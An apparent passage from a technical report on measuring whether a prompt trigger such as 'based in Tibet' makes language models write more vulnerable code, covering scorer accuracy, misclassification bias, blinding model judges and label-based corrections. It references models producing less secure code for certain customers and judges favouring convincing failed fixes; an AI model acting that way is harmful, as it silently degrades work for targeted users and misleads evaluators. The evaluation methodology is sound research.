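| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned for this task | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The three general-purpose models flagged about nine in ten vulnerable programs, but also most of the secure ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 84% of a collection in which only half the programs are vulnerable. A judge that flags this much code could have produced the 85% baseline in the failed replication even if the code had been much better, although the reader who inspected that code agreed with the judge. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent false alarms may also be real flaws missing from the dataset's labels.

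The tiny fine-tuned model was by far the best, but it was trained on other programs from the same dataset. On the 142 model-written programs, its sensitivity fell to 0.78 and its specificity to 0.88, for a J of 0.66, which is still good. Xu and colleagues cross-checked the human labels for this test with three language models, so the labels were not fully independent of such models.

### When experts disagree

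All of these figures depend on the reference standard being right. To create one for RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts to label the same 50 programs as secure or not. The experts used the same definition but agreed on only 33 programs (66%).

| | Second expert: insecure | Second expert: secure |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: insecure | 18 | 2 |
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 |

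The first expert would report that 40% of this code is insecure, and the second would report 66%. That 26-point gap is three times the shift that CrowdStrike found for Tibet. If the first expert's labels are the reference standard, the second expert has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.50 and a J of 0.40. Swapping their roles gives a J of 0.43. A tool with a J of 0.4 against either expert would match that expert's labels about as well as the other expert does.

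The RiskyPy judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. On the 33 programs where the experts agreed, it gave the same answer 85% of the time. Judges of other kinds of code also seem to have trouble with the cases that people find hard. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of bug fixes, 14 of a model judge's 22 false positives were on fixes that the human raters had disagreed about. Leaving out disputed programs will therefore tend to overstate a judge's accuracy.

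Experienced reviewers can disagree even about whether a program works. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues gave 30 programs to three reviewers with at least six years of Python experience. One rejected 3 programs and another rejected 24. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.09. The two security experts had a kappa of 0.36.

The reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study reached a kappa of 0.94 on the 108 programs that both labeled. They judged whether a program contained one named weakness, which is a much narrower question than whether code is secure in general. The general question leaves each expert to decide how likely an attack must be, and how much harm it must do, before calling code insecure.

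This means that "the true rate of vulnerable code" has no single value until someone sets a standard. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the second expert called the program insecure, so the two differed mainly in strictness. Either expert could still compare two arms fairly by applying the same standard to both, ideally without knowing which arm a program came from.

But a strict expert and a lenient one may reach different conclusions about the same trigger. If the trigger turns borderline code into plainly dangerous code, the lenient expert will see an increase in insecure programs, while the strict one will see no increase because they already counted the borderline code as insecure. With a poor baseline, evaluators should therefore report the comparison at more than one level of strictness. Testing the code with an exploit removes most of this judgment, but it shows only whether a particular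 attack worked.

### Why published accuracy doesn't transfer

CodeQL's measured accuracy varies too much between studies for an evaluator to take its sensitivity and specificity from one of them and use them in a new experiment. In the studies above, CodeQL had a J of 0.85 with scenario-specific queries and 0.23 on GPT-4o's programs. Xu and colleagues found a J of 0.005 on CyberNative and −0.17 on their 142 labeled programs. The last figure has a standard error of about 0.08 because the sample is small, but sampling error cannot explain a range this wide.

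An analyzer's overall sensitivity is an average over different kinds of flaws, so it depends on how common each kind is in the test programs. Suppose an analyzer catches 90% of SQL injection flaws but no weak password hashing. If 80% of the vulnerable programs contain SQL injection and the rest have weak hashing, its sensitivity is 72%. If the proportions are reversed, the same analyzer's sensitivity is 18%.

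The hashing example is realistic. In the files that Pourleyli and colleagues studied, neither Bandit nor Semgrep raised an alert in the weak password hashing category, but the agent confirmed nine such flaws in files that had passed both tools. An evaluator who scored CrowdStrike's Uyghur-themed web application with these two analyzers might therefore have missed its insecure password storage. If a trigger changes which flaws a model writes, the tool's accuracy can also differ between the arms.

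An analyzer's accuracy can vary by programming language because each language needs its own rules. The CyberSecEval detector has one set of rules for C and C++ and another that covers languages such as Java and Python. Its recall of 79% is an average across languages, so an experiment in a single language needs the figure for that language.

The choice of tool and settings can also change the measured baseline. On the RiskyPy tasks, Bandit flagged or could not clear 90% of the programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, compared with 67% for Semgrep. Lunghi and colleagues counted only Bandit alerts of medium or higher severity and confidence, and a different threshold would have changed the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

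Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. A common defense of static analyzers is that they undercount flaws but still rank models correctly. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier study in which two scanners found far fewer flaws than a manual search, but the relative difference between two models stayed about the same. This can happen if a scanner misses the same share of flaws in both models' code and raises few false alarms.

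The results on SecEvalPlus fit that defense. The analyzers flagged few programs by any of the three models that Lunghi and colleagues tested, but the models with more insecure programs also had more flagged ones. On RiskyPy, false alarms would have led an evaluator who relied on the analyzers to pick the wrong model as the safer one. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had the lowest share of insecure programs, 45.5%, but the highest share of flagged ones, 89.6%. Qwen2.5-72B had 58.0% insecure and 76.8% flagged. The analyzers wrongly flagged 86% of DeepSeek's secure programs and 71% of Qwen's.

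## How scoring errors shrink, inflate or reverse a measured shift

An analyzer that makes the same errors in both arms can badly misestimate how much code is vulnerable and still show the correct direction of a trigger's effect. If its errors differ between the arms, it can show an effect that doesn't exist, even when its estimate of the rate in each arm is nearly right.

Suppose that a share *p* of the programs in one arm are truly vulnerable. The scorer flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity (Se). It also flags a fraction of the secure programs equal to one minus its specificity (Sp), which is its false-alarm rate. The flagged share *q* is therefore

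*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − Sp) + *J* × *p*

where *J* is Youden's J. If the error rates are the same without the trigger (*p*₀) and with it (*p*₁), the false-alarm term cancels in the subtraction:

*q*₁ − *q*₀ = *J* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

### The cost of equal errors

On the GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labeled, CodeQL had a sensitivity of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.108, which gives a J of 0.232. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's figures of 19% without the trigger and 27.2% with it, CodeQL would flag 15.2% and 17.1% of the programs, and the 8.2-point shift would shrink to 1.9 points.

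Detecting a smaller difference takes many more responses. The table uses the earlier formula for 80% power and assumes independent responses.

| True rates without and with the trigger | Responses per arm, perfect scorer | Responses per arm, CodeQL's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 5,900 |
| 85% and 93.2% | 220 | 9,300 |
| 85% and 90.0% | 680 | 25,000 |
| 85% and 86.5% | 8,300 | 270,000 |

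Scoring errors increase the required sample size most when the baseline is poor. With a perfect scorer, a baseline of 85% would be measured as 85%, and rates near 100% vary little by chance. CodeQL would flag only about 31% of the programs at that baseline, and a rate of 31% varies much more. The comparison in the last row would need nearly nine times as many responses in each arm as CrowdStrike collected per model for all 121 prompts.

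The static-analysis run in the failed replication had 282 responses per arm. With a perfect scorer, an experiment of that size would have 64% power to detect a shift from 19% to 27.2%. With CodeQL's error rates, it would have about 9% power. Detecting the same shift with a more accurate scorer would take far fewer responses than with CodeQL. If the scorer made 8 errors in 85 responses, as CrowdStrike's judge did, the experiment would need about 550 responses per arm if all the errors were misses and 740 if all were false alarms.

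*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives the same formula for disease rates and credits it to a 1956 paper. Using known error rates to calculate the true difference doesn't remove the need for a larger sample, though the paper suggests it could. Dividing the measured difference by J restores its size on average, but it also multiplies the chance variation by the same factor, so the power stays the same.

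Scoring errors also shrink ratios, by an amount that depends on the baseline. According to CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, when about 5% of the exposed group has the outcome, a five-point fall in specificity can leave an observed risk ratio of only 1.2. False alarms distort the ratio in that case because true cases are so rare. With a poor baseline, secure programs are rare, and missed flaws hide any change in the number of secure programs. If 85% of programs were vulnerable at baseline and a trigger made a tenth of the secure ones vulnerable, the number that CodeQL leaves unflagged would fall by only 0.5%.

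### Why shrinkage does not make a result conservative

Gullen and colleagues found "some comfort" in this shrinkage because the true difference should be at least as large as the measured one. Many researchers still defend a positive result this way. The argument holds for the average of repeated studies, but any single study can overestimate the effect.

Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of 5,000 exposed and 5,000 unexposed people. In one setting, exposure raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%. Exposure measurements had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whether or not the person became ill. The estimated risk ratio averaged 1.28, below the true 1.5. Even so, 19% of the studies overestimated the true ratio, and in 9% exposure appeared protective. When the baseline risk was 10%, giving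 ten times as many cases, almost no study had either error.

These errors were in the exposure, but *Information bias*, a chapter on evaluating cancer studies from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the same warning about errors in the outcome. In the running example, suppose an evaluator scores 100 responses per arm with CodeQL and the trigger truly adds 8.2 points. The measured difference would exceed 8.2 points about 11% of the time and would suggest that the trigger made the code safer about 36% of the time.

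Jurek and colleagues note that the rule also requires exactly equal error rates, and that small departures from equality can push the estimate away from zero. The rule also assumes that scoring errors don't interact with other biases, such as selection, which is a problem if a trigger changes what the model refuses.

Turning a scale into a yes/no verdict can break the rule too. Suppose a judge's severity scores are equally noisy in both arms and the evaluator counts 3 or more as vulnerable. The judge will often score a true 3 as a 2, but will rarely score a true 5 that low. If a trigger turns true 3s into 5s, the judge's sensitivity rises, so the flagged share rises even though the share of vulnerable programs is the same. The code has become worse because its vulnerabilities are more severe, but the higher yes/no rate wrongly suggests that more programs are vulnerable.

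### When the errors differ between arms

The flagged share in an arm equals the true share plus a net error, *b*:

*b* = (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*) − (1 − Se) × *p*

The scoring error in an arm's measured rate, *b*, is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by the number of programs in that arm. The measured difference between the arms with and without the trigger is therefore wrong by *b*₁ − *b*₀, where *b*₁ is the error with the trigger and *b*₀ the error without it. High overall accuracy does little to limit this error. If the arms are equal in size and overall accuracy is 91%, the two arms' shares of wrongly scored programs add up to 18%. If all the errors with the trigger were false alarms and all those without it were misses, they would create a false shift of 18 percentage points, more than twice the shift CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

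Separating the shrinkage from the rest shows what unequal errors do:

*q*₁ − *q*₀ = *J*₀ × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) × *p*₁ + (FA₁ − FA₀) × (1 − *p*₁)

Here FA is the false-alarm rate. The first term is the true difference, scaled down by the scorer's J when the trigger is absent. The other two terms come from differential error, and they remain even if the trigger has no effect on the code.

The mathematics is well established. In 1954, Bross analyzed misclassification in comparisons of two groups. One example was a mental health survey that can't give everyone a psychiatric diagnosis and so relies on a questionnaire cut-off. An evaluator who runs an analyzer because expert review is too expensive has much the same problem. Copeland and colleagues extended the analysis to relative risk in 1977.

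The table shows the false shift that appears when a trigger has no effect on security but changes one of the scorer's error rates.

| Change in the scorer with the trigger | Baseline of 19% | Baseline of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity rises by 10 points | +1.9 points | +8.5 points |
| False-alarm rate rises by 10 points | +8.1 points | +1.5 points |

*The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, a study of medical screening, attributes most of the bias to false alarms, particularly differences in their rate between groups. That makes sense for diseases that most people don't have. When a model's baseline is poor, flaws are common, so an evaluator should worry more about whether the scorer catches them equally well in both arms.

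At a baseline of 85%, a rise in CodeQL's sensitivity from 34% to 44% would produce a false shift about as large as the one in CrowdStrike's experiment. An even smaller change in sensitivity can hide a real effect. If the trigger truly raised the vulnerable share from 85% to 93.2%, CodeQL would show an increase of 1.9 points if its error rates were the same with and without the trigger. A drop in sensitivity of about 2 points would cancel this increase, and a larger drop would make the trigger appear to lower the vulnerable share. In general, the measured shift reverses sign when the part caused by the change in error rates is opposite in direction to the shrunken true difference and larger than it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) derives the same condition for companies that use model judges to test product changes.

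Collecting more responses makes a false shift more likely to appear statistically significant. Suppose a trigger leaves a model's behavior at its 85% baseline but raises CodeQL's sensitivity by 5 points. The chance of a significant result is about 10% with 100 responses per arm, 53% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. A weak scorer requires more responses, but they are useful only if its error rates are nearly equal in the two arms.

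### How a trigger can change the scorer's errors

A change in output length is probably the simplest way for scoring errors to inflate a measured shift. Suppose an analyzer has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm for every ten lines of secure code. It would wrongly flag 9.6% of secure 100-line programs and 18.2% of secure 200-line programs. If a trigger doubled the length of the model's programs from 100 to 200 lines, the flagged share would rise by about 7 points even if the vulnerable share stayed at 19%.

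A trigger that prompts more error handling could also lower CodeQL's sensitivity, because error handling can make CodeQL lose track of dangerous data. A trigger could also lead the model to choose a library or language that CodeQL covers less well. For example, the word "industrial" might produce more C and less Python.

Some pipelines use fixed rules for clear cases and send the rest to a model judge. A trigger can then change the overall scoring error rate by changing how many programs go to the judge, even if the rules and the judge are each as accurate as before.

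The trigger itself can also affect a model judge's scores if the judge is given the prompt or the code contains a customer's name. The judge might rate the same flaw as more severe in software for a power grid than in software for a fan club. The higher rating may reasonably reflect the possible harm, but it isn't evidence that the model wrote worse code.

Scoring errors can distort the total even if their rates on each task are the same with and without the trigger. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that the scorer's accuracy on tasks where the outcome changes determines the result. Suppose that a trigger introduces a flaw into the program for 10 of 100 tasks and removes one for 5. The true effect is a 5-point increase in flawed programs. If the new flaws are in password hashing, where the analyzer has a J of 0.1, and the removed ones are SQL injection, where it has a J of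 0.9, the expected measured difference is (10 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9)/100, a decrease of 3.5 points. A J averaged over all tasks would not reveal this reversal.

Li also measured how often differential error matters when comparing versions of an AI agent rather than versions of a prompt. Three model judges assessed bug fixes for 250 problems in real software projects, and the projects' own tests were the reference standard. Across 20 pairs of agent versions, 32 of the 60 comparisons (one per judge and pair) had detectable differential error. In eight comparisons, the judge's scores indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges also accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents, presumably because those fixes looked more convincing.

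In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the reference standard did not count. A trigger might cause a similar distortion by changing a model's coding style. However, the distortion may well be smaller, because one model with two prompts should produce more similar work than two agents.

### An audit of matched cases

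Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied this problem in comparisons between prompts. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six conditions that included an unprompted first answer, a neutral request to reconsider, and several kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using rules for most responses and passing ambiguous ones to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reference standard was another model, Mistral Large 3.

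On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 and agreed with the reference 92% of the time. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) when the prompt contained a soft cue to 33.3% (7 of 21) for the unprompted answers. By the reference labels, 21% of the soft-cue responses and 56% of the unprompted ones contained unsupported claims, a gap of 35 points. The scorer's rates were 17% and 71%, which inflated the gap to 54 points.

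Crayton then tested the comparisons directly on 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question. Every case had one response to each of the same four follow-up prompts. The reference model and a second model, MiniMax M3, each labeled all 1,200 responses.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Reference model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge vs. a neutral request | +9.3 points | +2.3 points | +2.3 points |
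| Also insisting that the subject exists vs. a neutral request | +11.3 points | +7.0 points | +10.7 points |
| The same insistent prompt vs. telling the model to assume existence and answer directly | −16.3 points | −16.7 points | −19.0 points |

The 9.3-point effect fell to 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.2 to +7.8. The scorer had overstated it by 7.0 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8. So there is stronger evidence that the scorer distorted this comparison than that the prompt had any effect. The other two effects kept their direction, and the scorer's estimate of the largest was almost exactly right.

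The reference labels are the main weakness. Crayton collected no human labels, so these figures measure disagreement between automatic systems. The two reference models disagreed on 4.75% of responses, and changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point effect would erase it. Comparing the two models also would not reveal any errors they share.

The differences in false-alarm rates between conditions were also not statistically significant, either in an overall test (p = 0.105) or for the largest pairwise gap after correction for 15 comparisons. The rates at the two extremes come from only 38 and 21 responses. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates would take about 292 responses per condition that the reference marks as free of unsupported claims. In a coding experiment where 85% of programs are insecure at baseline, collecting 292 secure programs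 would take almost 2,000 responses per arm.

Crayton found a larger gap in another audit. An automatic judge for a sycophancy test detected 36% of the cases in which a model accepted a false premise after a neutral prompt (65 of 183), but 69% after a prompt that asserted the premise (170 of 246). The judge was Crayton's own version, and models again supplied the reference labels. Still, the 34-point difference in sensitivity is much too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for some similarity between responses from the same conversation.

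Checking the scorer on the comparison being measured is much more informative than checking its accuracy in general. An evaluator testing "based in Tibet" could take the same tasks from both arms, have an expert label each pair of programs, and compare the difference between arms in the expert's labels with the difference in the scorer's. Using only difficult programs would be a mistake because the result would not represent the scorer's accuracy in the full experiment. The same scorer's F1 was 0.669 on a sample that Crayton deliberately filled with hard cases.

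### Hiding the trigger from the judge

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which a blinded assessor and an unblinded one, who knew which treatment each patient had received, judged the same outcome, usually in the same patients. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio in favor of the new treatment by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

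In clinical trials, unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups, which biased the comparison in favor of the new treatment. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. In an experiment with two arms of 250 responses, 3% is 15 responses. If all 15 were in one arm and were misscored in the same direction, they would move that arm's rate by 6 points.

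Other evidence is less clear. Moustgaard (2020) compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no average effect of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. These comparisons are weaker than that of Hróbjartsson and colleagues, who compared blinded and unblinded assessments within each trial, because separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. The trials Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied mostly had subjective outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed well. A severity score from 1 to 5 is closer to those outcomes, while whether an exploit returned a planted file is closer to an objective outcome such as a death count.

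The clinical figures don't predict the size of a model judge's bias, because the judge doesn't hope for a treatment to succeed. But blinding it takes little effort, so there is little reason not to. The evaluator should give the judge only the code, without the system prompt, the model's reasoning or any surrounding explanation. A script can delete the comments and replace names that reveal the customer, whether in variables, file names, web addresses or displayed text. Both arms should get the same neutral placeholders, because the judge could also identify an arm by its missing names.

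The replacements must not alter the flaws. A hard-coded password that contains "Tibet" should become another hard-coded password, and the program should still pass its tests. Security tests and exploits should run on the original code.

The scorer will still be able to tell which arm some programs came from. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinding had clearly failed, for example because X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. A web application built around Uyghur culture could be just as recognizable with every name removed. To check, the evaluator can ask a separate model to guess which arm each program came from. With 200 programs split evenly between two arms, a success rate above about 57% would suggest that some clue remains.

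The evaluator can also measure the judge's reaction to the trigger directly by having it score two copies of each finished program, one with a comment naming a customer in Tibet and the other with a comment naming a customer in Portugal. The copies are otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in the scores is the judge's error. This test would not detect errors caused by longer programs or unfamiliar libraries, and blinding would not remove them. The evaluator would still need an expert to label matched programs from both arms.

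## Correcting the estimate with a labelled sample

If a scorer's errors may differ between the two arms, an evaluator can ask experts to label a random sample of programs and use those labels to correct the scores. One family of methods estimates the scorer's error rates and uses them to estimate the true share from the flagged share. The other measures the average gap between the scores and the labels and subtracts it from the average score.

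### Inverting the error rates

The flagged share is *q* = (1 − Sp) + *J* × *p*, where *p* is the true vulnerable share. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − (1 − Sp)) / *J*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a scorer with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80% flags 64% of programs, the corrected estimate is (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.55, or 80%.

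The labels give only estimates of the error rates, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the scorer checks *N* programs in an arm and experts label a random *m* of them. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1/*m* − 1/*N*) × [*p* × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − *p*) × Sp(1 − Sp)] / *J*²

The first term is the sampling error that would remain if experts labeled all *N* programs. The second comes from uncertainty in the error rates, and it grows without limit as *J* approaches zero.

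The correction is already useless at CodeQL's accuracy on GPT-4o's programs (*J* = 0.232). With 1,000 scored and 150 labeled programs per arm and true rates of 85% and 93.2%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be ±41 percentage points. Using only the 150 labels per arm would give ±7 points.

The method also fails if the scorer flags nothing, because with *q* = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

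### Subtracting the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the scorer's rate using its error on the labelled sample, and doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a scorer flags 70% of all programs in an arm. Among the labelled programs, it flags 68%, while the experts find 80% vulnerable. The scorer's rate is 12 points too low there, so the corrected rate for the arm is 70 + 12 = 82%.

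The same calculation can start from the labels:

estimate = (vulnerable share of labeled programs) + *λ* × (flagged share of all programs − flagged share of labeled programs)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting *λ* = 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that *λ* = 1/*J* gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the labeled sample happens to contain too many or too few flagged programs.

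Write *y* = 1 for a program the experts call vulnerable and *s* = 1 for one the scorer flags. For any fixed *λ*, the variance is

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1/*m* − 1/*N*) × Var(*y* − *λs*)

The tuned version, PPI++, estimates the *λ* that minimizes this. For yes/no scores and large samples, the best value is the vulnerable share among flagged programs minus the vulnerable share among unflagged ones. This difference can't exceed 1. Rogan-Gladen's multiplier, 1/*J*, is never below 1 for a scorer that beats chance, so it is too large unless the scorer is perfect.

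In large samples, estimators based on the efficient influence function have the lowest variance possible for a well-behaved estimator. They replace each score with the expected label for programs with that score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method matches PPI++ for yes/no scores. It can have lower variance than PPI++ for severity scores from 1 to 5, because a step from 1 to 2 may raise the chance of a real flaw more than a step from 4 to 5.

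Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, applies a similar correction to each program. It starts with the predicted label. If an expert checked the program, it subtracts the predicted label from the expert's label, divides the difference by the program's known chance of being checked, and adds the result to the prediction. The evaluator can then use the corrected values in an ordinary regression.

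To compare two arms with different tasks, the evaluator corrects each arm separately, subtracts one rate from the other, and adds the variances. If both arms use the same tasks, the correction can work on differences. For each task, let *d* be the expert's verdict with the trigger minus the verdict without it, and let *g* be the same difference in the scores. The estimate is

(mean *d* over labeled tasks) + *λ* × (mean *g* over all tasks − mean *g* over labeled tasks)

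If the labeled tasks are a random sample, the term in the second parentheses averages zero, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed *λ*, even if the trigger changes the scorer's error rates.

### One data set, six estimates

In this invented data set, the scorer checks 1,000 programs per arm and experts label 150 of them.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 1,000 | 680 | 780 |
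| Labeled vulnerable, out of 150 | 120 (scorer flagged 96) | 126 (scorer flagged 113) |
| Labeled secure, out of 150 | 30 (scorer flagged 6) | 24 (scorer flagged 5) |

The scorer's false-alarm rate is about 20% in both arms, but its sensitivity is 80% without the trigger and 90% with it.

| Method | *λ* without and with the trigger | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
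| Raw scores | – | +10.0 points | +6.1 to +13.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both arms | – | +15.5 points | about +9 to +22 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 1.67 and 1.45 | +3.0 points | −9.5 to +15.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 and 1 | +3.3 points | −5.5 to +12.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.44 and 0.55 | +3.6 points | −3.8 to +11.1 |
| Labels alone | 0 and 0 | +4.0 points | −4.7 to +12.7 |

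The raw scores show a clear effect that the labels don't confirm. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates increases this discrepancy, because it assumes that scorer error has shrunk the difference and enlarges it to compensate. The other corrections all estimate a difference of 3 or 4 points, with intervals that include zero.

Among the methods that allow the scorer's errors to differ between the arms, only PPI++ gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, and only slightly. Its estimate is easy to compute by hand. Without the trigger, 94.1% of the labeled programs that the scorer flagged are vulnerable, as are 50% of those it didn't flag. The scorer flagged 68% of all programs, so the estimate is 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50%, or 80%.

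Using the same tasks in both arms would help more than the scorer's 2,000 scores do. If the experts' verdict differs between the arms on 16% of tasks, 150 labeled pairs alone would give an interval of ±6.4 points, compared with ±8.7 for separate tasks. Adding the scores would narrow it only to about ±5.8, assuming the scorer's mistakes in one arm are independent of those in the other.

### When the cheap scores add nothing

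The value of the scores depends on *ρ*², their squared correlation with the labels, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of labels that would be equally informative without any scores:

effective labels = *m* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *m*/*N*))

For yes/no scores, *ρ*² = *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), so it depends on the baseline as well as the scorer. The table applies both formulas to scorers from earlier sections, with 1,000 scored programs and 150 labeled ones.

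| Scorer | Effective labels at a 19% baseline | Effective labels at an 85% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, with its error rates on GPT-4o's programs | 159 | 154 |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge, on CyberNative | 153 | 154 |
| Small fine-tuned judge, on model-written programs | 217 | 192 |
| CrowdStrike's judge, if all its errors were misses | 428 | 220 |
| CrowdStrike's judge, if all its errors were false alarms | 264 | 499 |

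At the poor baseline, CodeQL's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as four extra labels would. The two versions of CrowdStrike's judge have the same overall accuracy, but at an 85% baseline the one that never misses a flaw is far more useful, because every program it leaves unflagged is secure. A judge that misses flaws leaves many vulnerable programs unflagged.

In simulations, Arawjo found that worthwhile gains began at a *ρ*² of about 0.4, where a corrected test performed as if it had roughly 1.5 times as many labels. Arawjo advises analyzing the labels alone when *ρ*² is below 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), however, argues that even modest agreement reduces the number of human reviews needed. This is true in theory for any *ρ*² above zero, but with few labels, the noise from estimating *λ* can cancel a small gain.

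### How the estimators compare in practice

Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by their variance in large samples. PPI++, the efficient-influence-function estimator and maximum likelihood tie for the lowest variance, followed by plain prediction-powered inference and then Rogan-Gladen. In simulations with 2,000 items, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. When the scorer's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

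They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the best methods, 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But those samples contained only 41 to 49 labels, and a standard calculation from the labels alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. Using the judges therefore apparently didn't improve precision, which is plausible because their *J* ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46.

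Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The methods that used separate error rates or PPI++ had labels for both models on a third of the questions, while the method that used shared error rates had labels only for Qwen.

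| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8 points) | Math (true difference +0.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, most likely because of an unlucky draw of labeled questions, as Fiedler used only one random split.

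The math result is a more useful warning for trigger experiments, because the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference where there was almost none. So an evaluator shouldn't share error rates between arms just because a small sample shows no significant difference between them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving the estimate when there are few labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together by maximum likelihood, but restricts the last two to ranges calculated from the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. On toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as collecting 10% more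 labels. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

If the ranges are fixed and wrong, having the scorer check more programs does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are common, a mistake about sensitivity matters most. At a baseline failure rate of 85%, it causes 5.7 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the false-alarm rate. They tested the method on single failure rates, not on differences between arms, where the biases might not cancel.

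Crayton tried a separate Rogan-Gladen correction for each prompt, using 48 labeled responses per arm. For the insistent prompt, the scorer had given a change of +11.3 points and the reference labels +7.0. The corrected estimate was +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval is too wide to show whether the prompt had any effect. The 48 labels per arm alone would have given an interval of about 20 points either side, so the scores added little precision.

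Crayton's labelled sample contained no missed cases in either arm. Assuming a sensitivity of exactly 100% would have made the interval too narrow, so Crayton used a Bayesian calculation that allowed for misses the sample didn't contain.

### Drawing the labeled sample

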